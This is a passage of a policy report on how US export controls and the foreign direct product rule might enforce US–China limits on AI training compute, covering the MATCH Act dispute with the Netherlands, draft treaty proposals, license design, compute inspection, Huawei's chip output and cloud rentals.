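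Europe has been less specific about how it might retaliate than about what it objects to. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is considering countermeasures. The EU could use its 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows tariffs and limits on public contracts in response to economic pressure. Withholding ASML's machines would hurt the US more, since American chip factories have no other source for the most advanced ones. But that would cost ASML far more than the MATCH Act would, so the threat isn't very credible.

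### Where the bill stands

As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Its supporters are trying to add it to the defense act for fiscal year 2027, because Congress passes a defense act every year and presidents rarely veto it. The House had passed its version of the defense bill by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). 葉 expects the final vote before the holiday recess. News reports still describe a 150-day deadline for allies, so the longer deadline in the House committee's text may not survive.

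Stanciuc says support for the bill has grown in Washington since November, when the press reported suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. The White House has distanced itself from the bill, describing it as Congress's own initiative, a senior European official told reporters.

The Dutch have therefore turned to Congress. On December 3 the lower house of the Dutch parliament decided to write to its American counterparts, a step that Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) calls unusual. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had called the bill "extremely unwise" that week, said the next day that the cabinet would send a letter too (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma has said the cabinet is also preparing for the bill to pass.

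### Refusal, delay, narrow rules and exemptions

Open refusal of this kind is rare, and the Netherlands is in a stronger position to refuse than most allies. Intel, Micron and TSMC's factory in Arizona all need ASML's machines and engineers, so the United States can't cut ASML off as it did ZTE. But ASML needs American lasers and software just as much, so the Dutch government has been careful to object to one bill and not to export controls in general. South Korea and Taiwan also make products that American companies can't do without, but they rely more directly on American forces or weapons and have refused much less in public.

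Allied governments' delays have kept more machines flowing to China than their refusals have. The Dutch controls began nearly 11 months after the American controls of October 2022, and ASML could ship some of the newly controlled machines under licenses until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders, mostly for less advanced chips, while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. That may be true, but Chinese factories still ended the year with far more lithography machines than they would have had if all three governments had acted together. A deadline of 150 or 240 days would give them another chance to stockpile. Both texts of the MATCH Act mention this risk, but only as something officials must address if they extend the deadline.

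A government can also adopt a control but keep it narrow. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 cover listed machines, while the American rules also restrict ordinary tools and engineers' work when the customer is an advanced factory. Where licensing is case by case, officials can also approve more or fewer applications from month to month without changing the regulation. Outsiders have difficulty measuring this, which is why the bill would have American officials examine how allies handle applications.

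South Korea has mostly asked for exemptions. Samsung makes roughly 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its main memory in Wuxi, so a strict reading of the October 2022 controls could have ruined both plants. Within days, BIS gave the companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the arrangement open-ended by naming both as approved users that could receive American tools without separate licenses. The plants kept running, but Washington could still withdraw the permission. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the arrangement on December 31, and it then approved shipments for 2026 only. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand or upgrade their technology.

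## Could the rule carry AI limits agreed with China to other countries?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and held another dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That September, the two governments also promised to meet again by November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical but give the technology different names. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

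President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

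None of this caps computing power or the size of a training run. As of December 5, 2026, the US and China have not agreed on any AI limits that the foreign direct product rule could extend to other countries. Any account of how the rule could do so has to be inferred from its text, its record and published treaty proposals.

### What treaty designers propose for non-parties

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out, and require approval and monitoring for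 runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and each have a veto. Countries outside it would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them:

| Item for sale | Buyer in a member country | Buyer in a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
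| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips made at 28 nanometers or below, and machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with the coalition's authorization |

The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep making them long after its country had left the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban such rentals too. They want access to chips to be a reason to join the treaty.

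*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement. It copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards, and member countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met them. Belfield argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. China would probably not belong to the agency at first. The plan relies on chips becoming outdated quickly, so that a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind.

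Both plans depend on members' own export controls. Scher and colleagues make each member government responsible for the controls and cite the American chip controls as a precedent, but the articles of their treaty don't mention the foreign direct product rule. Belfield's plan builds on the existing American controls, which include the rule, and on allies' cooperation with them. If every chipmaking country joined, Taiwanese law would cover TSMC's sales, Dutch law would cover ASML's, and the United States would not need to claim jurisdiction over either.

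The rule would matter where members' controls left gaps. A chipmaking country might stay out of the agreement, or join but take a year to pass its own law. The Netherlands took almost 11 months to follow the American controls of 2022. Taiwan is the most likely gap, because China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It isn't a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until a similar arrangement existed for chips, the rule could cover TSMC's sales to non-parties.

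### Does US law allow it?

BIS's main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. 4811) permits export restrictions that significantly further US foreign policy or fulfill the country's "declared international obligations". A treaty with China would create such an obligation, but a non-binding deal would not, at least in the ordinary legal sense.

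The difference matters less than it seems, because foreign policy is a separate ground for controls. The same section also mentions carrying out "commitments" under international "arrangements", including export control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on dual-use goods, is non-binding, and BIS has based controls on it since the 1990s. BIS could also cite national security. In November 2026 it justified its control on rented computing power by saying that such power could train advanced models for weapons programs and cyberattacks. It could give nearly the same justification for controls aimed at an unlimited training run in a country outside the agreement.

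Jurisdiction is the weaker point. The act lets the president control reexports by foreigners of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but it doesn't specify when a chip made in Taiwan is such an item. BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to decide that. A foreign buyer could argue that Congress never meant the phrase to be read so broadly, and federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

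The buyer would struggle to get that far, because the act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but few such claims succeed. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labor, argued that the act did not let BIS list anyone for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that argument unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing. A court that accepts protecting human rights as a reason for an export control would probably accept limiting dangerous AI as one too.

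Congress could do more than the courts. A binding treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A non-binding deal would need no vote, though since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of important ones. Congress could pass a joint resolution overturning BIS's regulation, but a president who had made the deal would veto the resolution. Congress could also refuse to fund the license system, or forbid BIS from approving AI chips for China. That ban alone might end the deal, since China would have little reason to help police other countries if it could not buy chips itself.

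A non-binding deal would be easy to make and to drop. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and a new administration abandoned it four months later. Other governments would know this when deciding whether to pass their own laws.

### The letter about Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department had already used the same statute in a far more doubtful way. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users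 from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department eased the restriction on June 26 by letting some American companies use Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days.

The letter was the same type as the one that restricted TSMC's shipments in November 2024. The Commerce Department did not need the foreign direct product rule to issue it, because the models were American. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter's legal basis was weak. The department cited a section of the EAR that covers military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, but neither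 provision makes the use of a model an export.

The essay's main argument is that Fable's users receive only answers, not the model's weights or source code. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and it had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release. The department's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on a huge number of its answers. But engineers can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the EAR do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind.

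A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

An AI-limits license for chips would have a firmer legal basis, because a seller ships a chip from one country to another. But the letter still matters for any such plan, because it showed that officials will use the statute first and leave the legal argument for later, and it showed foreign governments how quickly they could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, the letter led to calls abroad for AI that the United States can't switch off.

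### Drafting an AI-limits license

If the United States and China capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, BIS would need to write a new license requirement. It would hardly need to change section 734.9, because that section already covers advanced chips going anywhere in the world.

BIS would first have to decide how much computing power a buyer in a country outside the agreement could have without a license, which depends on the cap. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for the Nvidia H100, which assume that a developer gets half of the chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers. The last column shows how long a run would take with 760 H100s, about the number at which the November 2026 control on data centers begins.

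| Cap on a training run | H100s that could reach it in a year | Their total processing performance (TPP) | Time for 760 H100s to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 32 | 0.5 million | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 320 | 5 million | 5 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 3,200 | 51 million | 4 years |

(These times are close to the fastest possible. DeepSeek got only about 30 percent as much computation out of each chip when it trained V3, so its runs would take about three times as long.)

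For a cap of 10²⁶, the current threshold of 12 million TPP would be stricter than necessary, and BIS could raise it to perhaps 25 million. For a cap of 10²⁴, the current threshold would be far too high, because a data center just below it could break the cap in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the cap came down as AI methods improved, BIS would also have to lower its threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, and later estimates put the reduction higher.

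The second provision would be a list of countries that had accepted the limits. BIS already does something similar by exempting 33 countries from its license requirements for chipmaking machines. The difficulty is deciding what counts as acceptance. Joining the treaty would be the simplest test, but it would exclude Taiwan. Belfield's test, whether a country meets the safeguards in practice, is better because it would admit Taiwan and exclude a treaty member that didn't implement the safeguards. But someone would have to judge each country, and China would not leave that to BIS alone.

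BIS could also let an individual buyer accept the limits when its government had not. The license would require the buyer to keep runs within the cap, report regularly, admit inspectors and get permission before reselling the chips. Companies in countries outside the agreement could then keep buying chips, but this would fail if their governments refused to let the inspectors in.

A license condition covers only chips that need a license. For chips already in a data center, BIS could copy its November control and treat a switch to training above the cap as a transfer to a new use. If the owner had always trained models of that size, there would be no change of use, and BIS could only threaten to withhold the next generation of chips.

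BIS would also have to end the exemption for American-owned data centers. Under an agreement to cap training, an American company that broke the cap in Johor would be as much of a problem as a Malaysian one. China would also see the exemption as a way for American companies to cheat.

### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Some would work now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested that software on customers who disguise their work. A building's electricity meter can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation.

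A counter on the chip would give much better evidence, because it could add up the operations in a training run. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. In general, the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready, so the first licenses would have to rely on billing records and inspectors. BIS has too few officers abroad to do the inspections, so the agreement would need a new inspectorate.

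Billing records could help identify large training runs. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on H100-class chips, so no operator could mistake it for a small job. Ansari describes a proposal for operators to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. BIS could require a report at 14 million chip-hours, half of the total. A less efficient developer would trigger the report earlier in its run.

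### The data center in Johor

The Malaysian owner of the data center in Johor now wants 10,000 of the Korean accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Each is about as fast as an H100, so the order comes to 160 million TPP, far above a threshold of 25 million.

| Order for Johor | If Malaysia has accepted the limits | If it has not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 accelerators, Malaysian owner | No license, but the seller reports the shipment | License refused unless the owner accepts the limits and inspection |
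| 10,000 accelerators, American owner | The same | The same |
| 500 accelerators, either owner | No license | No license, unless the site is linked to others |

This is looser than current law for a small order from a Malaysian owner but stricter for the American owner of a large site.

If Malaysia has not accepted the limits but the owner has, BIS grants a license and the chips arrive. A customer then rents all 10,000 of them. After 58 days, the customer's use passes 14 million chip-hours, and the operator reports it. Inspectors ask for the training records, the customer refuses, and BIS revokes the license.

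The plan is weakest at this point. Revoking the license would stop further shipments. BIS could also put the operator on the Entity List, and under General Prohibition 10 other companies could not knowingly service the chips. But the accelerators would keep running, and if nobody intervened, the customer could pass the cap in another 58 days, long before the machines wore out. Only the Malaysian authorities could enter the building and switch them off, and Malaysia has not joined the agreement. So a license for a very large cluster in a country outside the agreement would be risky even if the buyer accepted every condition. BIS might do better to limit the size of such clusters, so that any forbidden run would take years.

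Belfield describes a technical alternative. Each chip would carry a small extra processor that needed a regularly renewed digital certificate, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate lapsed. BIS could then enforce a revocation remotely. But buyers would have to trust whoever issued the certificates, and after June 2026 few foreign governments would want the United States to hold that power alone. Ansari also counts hardware-based enforcement among the least mature methods.

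BIS could also add a penalty after training by reviving the version of the rule for AI model weights. A model trained on these accelerators above the cap could then be subject to the EAR, and cloud companies would need a license to move it to another country. This would do little against a government that wanted the model for itself or a developer that had already published the weights.

### A rule against China in a deal with China

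BIS has used the rule mainly to keep technology from China, and the headquarters test and two of the Entity List footnotes target mostly Chinese companies. To carry out a deal like Scher and colleagues', BIS would have to approve most AI chips for China while refusing them to a country such as Brazil, which officials in Washington and Beijing would find strange. China's government, which calls the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", would have to support its use, and members of Congress who want tighter controls on China would have to accept looser ones.

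The best reply is that rivals have shared a system like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975, after India's first nuclear test. They agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons and kept them through the worst years of the late Cold War. They could do this without trusting each other in general because both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small.

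US law is not much of an obstacle either. BIS can change its license policy without changing its jurisdiction, as it did for H200-class chips in January 2026. It could keep its controls on the Chinese military and still approve chips for inspected civilian data centers.

But the Soviet Union had its own nuclear industry and did not need American reactors, whereas China still wants American-designed chips and foreign chipmaking machines. A deal that left China dependent on BIS's approval would look like containment, but ending that dependence would remove much of the United States' leverage if China later broke the limits. The negotiators would have to settle this before turning to countries outside the agreement. The draft treaty would allow chips to be approved more freely than machines, but this would leave China dependent on foreign factories, which it may well not accept.

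Whether the deal is a treaty or an informal agreement matters more for China than for the United States. China's 2021 blocking rules exempt measures under treaties that China has joined, so if a treaty provided for the use of the US rule, Chinese companies could comply without risking a blocking order. Under an informal agreement, they would have to get an exemption or count on the Chinese government not to issue a blocking order.

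### Would the chipmaking countries cooperate?

The Netherlands has just told Washington that it will not accept orders about ASML. It might object even more to enforcing limits that the United States and China had negotiated without it. South Korea and Taiwan could ask why their companies should turn away customers in India or Brazil to protect that agreement.

These companies might nonetheless gain from the deal. The present controls cost them sales in China, one of their largest markets, so an agreement that reopened part of that market and closed smaller ones could raise their revenue. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would probably reduce ASML's revenue.

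TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 without any order from Taiwan's government, and it would probably do the same to a buyer in a country outside the treaty. But if a foundry refused, the United States could hardly cut it off from US technology without damaging its own AI industry, which depends on the same factories. The rule could put pressure on a reluctant company or fill the gap while a parliament was slow to pass a law, but it couldn't replace the consent of the Dutch or Taiwanese government for long. Scher and colleagues would allow countries with leverage over AI development to join the council that runs the treaty. The chipmaking countries would be obvious candidates, and a seat would give them a reason to enforce the limits under their own law.

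### Licenses as favors

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application, so the arrangement was legally doubtful, but the companies did not want to sue. The government also made an export control part of a wider bargain when it suspended the Affiliates Rule during the trade truce.

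Under an AI-limits license, such trades would do more damage. Suppose a rich Gulf state offers a large investment in the United States and receives 100,000 chips without inspections. Other countries would learn that the limits were negotiable, and China would have a reason to make exceptions for its partners. At American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a similar exception in 2008 for India, which had never joined the NPT.

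The best protection against unfair licensing decisions is to give officials less discretion. BIS could publish the exact conditions for a license and automatically grant one to any buyer that met them. The United States and China could also see each other's license decisions, and either could veto an approval for a non-party. The draft treaty already gives both countries a veto over the decisions of its technical body. These checks would work fairly well against favors that only one country wanted, but they would not stop the two from trading exceptions. A company that lost a license unfairly would also have almost no chance in an American court. Congress could write the conditions into a statute, which would be harder to get around than a regulation.

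### Countries that never agreed

Under the law of treaties, an agreement between two countries creates no obligations for a third without its consent. But limits agreed by the US and China could still restrict what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia with Korean-designed chips from Taiwan, even though Malaysia had no part in setting them. Belfield concedes that critics could call such a system unfair and arrogant, as they have called the NPT, and expects that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

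Supporters can reply that refusing to sell something is not the same as giving orders. Malaysia could still train any model on chips it made or bought elsewhere. A company that wanted the restricted chips would accept the conditions when it signed for the license. Nuclear suppliers in the NPT have attached safeguards to their exports for half a century, including exports to countries outside the treaty. If one dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere, other countries also have an interest in how AI is developed in Johor.

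This reply works well for countries that control their own exports. It works less well for the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States would refuse to let Taiwan sell a Korean company's chips. The European objection of 1982 applies here too, although AI limits would serve other countries' safety as well as American policy. That difference matters more if one thinks unlimited training would be very dangerous. Scher and colleagues think it could kill everyone, so they would also authorize sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a non-party that was building superintelligence. A license requirement is mild by comparison, but a government that reads both provisions in one treaty may not feel it has a free choice.

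Countries would be more likely to consent if membership offered more than relief from a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to AI, and an agreement could include such guarantees. It could promise notice before any cutoff, allow access to be revoked only if a country broke the limits, and give that country a hearing before someone other than BIS. The United States would have to give up some of the freedom it used in June 2026, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

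## What AI computing would stay out of reach?

If BIS adopted the AI-limits license and the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer in a country outside the agreement could no longer order a large cluster of Nvidia chips without accepting the cap. It could still buy Chinese chips, use chips already in its country, or rent computing power elsewhere. Eventually, someone might build a factory that needs no American technology.

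The table gives rough sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The last column assumes that a run at the cap takes about 3,200 H100s for a year, as calculated earlier, and that the chips do nothing else.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | About 7,200 |
| Chips installed outside the United States and China, around the start of 2026 | About 3 million | About 940 |
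| Foreign computing power rented by Chinese companies in 2026 | About 1 million | About 310 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | About 275 |
| Huawei's data center at Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | About 25 |

Nvidia's output is far larger than everything else in the table, so the rule would cover most new computing power. But the cap is so small compared with any of these amounts that someone could exceed it with a leak of less than 1% of Huawei's output.

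### Chinese-made chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026, but they still think the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

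The Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, gives an idea of how much computing power these chips can provide together. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much power the chips inside could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling four months earlier. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% range for its total computing power is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of the site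 at $6.4 billion so far and expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 but very large relative to the cap. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A month is more realistic, because the 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic behind that assumption. A developer could do the same run in a year with only about 6,400 Ascend 950s, or 0.4% of Huawei's 2026 output. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the better version, the chips would cost roughly $130 million.

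That calculation overstates what Huawei can offer, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A developer in Brazil would probably get less help. But the software is improving, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

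Huawei also depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. It estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 contain stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, half use a slower type of memory, and only 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only the Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

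Few of Huawei's Ascend chips seem to have left China so far. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of them to Chinese customers in its sales data, "absent evidence of significant sales outside China". Demand within China is enough to explain this. DeepSeek plans a large Ascend order for a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse because demand is growing faster than supply.

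A US–China agreement could remove that shortage. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. If the agreement let those developers buy from Nvidia again, Huawei would have spare Ascend chips and a reason to sell them abroad, most obviously to the countries the agreement had cut off.

In practice, only the Chinese government could stop those sales. The foreign direct product rule probably covers most Ascend chips, but BIS can't stop a shipment from Shenzhen. It could put the buyer on the Entity List, but that would have little effect on a company that the license had already cut off from American chips. China has its own export control law, and its rare earth controls show that it can license sensitive goods in detail. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require China to license AI chip exports in the same way.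 Each country would have to rely on the other to keep its commitments, which on the American side would fall to BIS.

### Making chips without American technology

Chinese and allied companies would find different steps hard to replace. China's largest problem is lithography. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will have their own advanced lithography machines before 2030, so it expects SMIC to reach at most the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process this decade. SMIC's best process now fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips.

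Huawei is trying to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometer process would. Yields may be the hardest part, because a stack needs at least two good dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of small phone dies had no defects, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI processor would have none.

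The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines and advanced memory, but their chipmakers still inspect wafers on machines from KLA, an American company, and design chips with American software. Companies outside the US already lead in some steps. Epoch AI's survey of chip-stacking tools lists Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria for bonding, DISCO of Japan for thinning wafers, and Tokyo Electron for etching the vertical connections. Camtek of Israel competes with KLA in inspection. A stacking line could therefore conceivably use no American-brand machines. Its products could still fall under the rule if the machines were made using listed American technology, or if the stack included a chip made elsewhere with American tools.

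None of the large Dutch, Japanese or South Korean companies appears to be trying to remove American technology from its whole production. TSMC told investors in 2020 that it wasn't working on a production line free of American technology, and its reasons still apply. Its best customers are American, and a factory without American tools would be very expensive and would mostly just allow it to sell to countries outside an agreement.

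Using the rule to limit AI might speed up this replacement. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that controls on so many countries could produce an "alternate AI stack" led by China. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody could test that prediction directly.

The record of the China controls suggests that they speed up China's replacement of foreign technology where its companies can still buy foreign tools and slow it where they can't. Most of the machines for bonding stacked chips are outside the controls. Besi, which makes such machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months, just as Huawei was turning to stacking. In memory, the Chinese company CXMT was starting production on about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts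 cited by Epoch AI expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. High memory prices would have encouraged some of this expansion without any controls. In lithography, where the controls are tightest, China still lacks the machines of its own that it has wanted for years.

An AI-limits license would give India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia new reasons to want an independent chip supply, but none of them could build an advanced chip industry within a decade, even with unlimited money. China could build one, but if the agreement let it buy chips, Chinese developers would have less need of Huawei's, and the effort to replace foreign chips might slow. The Chinese government would probably keep funding that effort anyway, given the 2020 US restrictions on Huawei.

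China's chip industry may become a large alternative supplier even if it never catches up. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory output, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times what Huawei makes now and more than enough for every country outside an agreement, though Nvidia would still be far ahead. After about 2030, the limits would depend as much on Chinese licenses as on American ones.

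### Chips that are already installed

A license requirement doesn't remove chips that a country already has. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, which leaves about 15% for everyone else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which a 15% share would be about 3 million. It puts China's part at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

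This figure is rough and probably already too low, since Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds that world total. It also includes Japan, Britain and the European Union, which might well join an agreement. But even if nine-tenths of the chips were in countries that joined, the remaining tenth could complete about 90 runs at the cap each year.

These chips will age slowly. Some will fail, and their owners would struggle to replace them. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59% of the original stock would still work after five years. A country could also keep its best cluster running with parts from its other clusters.

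Owners usually replace chips long before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Since August 2024 the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A country stuck with a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have matched the record in September 2024 but would have less than a tenth of today's record. Old chips are still useful, though. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024. A country that couldn't buy anything newer would have even more reason to keep such chips running.

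### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies are renting foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, more than that of all the Ascend chips Huawei will make that year. An October forecast put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. These rentals and reservations were legal at the time.

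The November 2026 rule has already disrupted the AI cloud business. Customers or suppliers have since delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of it, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The firm also thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep using foreign data centers to run finished models.

But the rule's headquarters test doesn't cover a Brazilian company, so one could rent the same servers, and an operator in Johor who had lost a Chinese tenant would welcome the business. A run at the cap would take 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $84 million at $3 per chip-hour, and the customer wouldn't have to buy a chip or build anything. There is plenty of capacity to rent, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

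To close this gap, BIS could extend the November control to customers from any country outside the agreement. That would work for data centers abroad, because BIS can attach the condition to their chips, but less well for those in Virginia, where the chips may never have left the country. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in May Chinese companies could legally rent chips even inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, pending in Congress, would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, supports the bill but warns that the Senate's text defines cloud services too narrowly.

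China would need a similar law, because its cloud companies could rent Huawei's Ascend chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to a developer in São Paulo without exporting them. A Chinese promise not to export AI chips would be worth little unless it also covered renting them out.

### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

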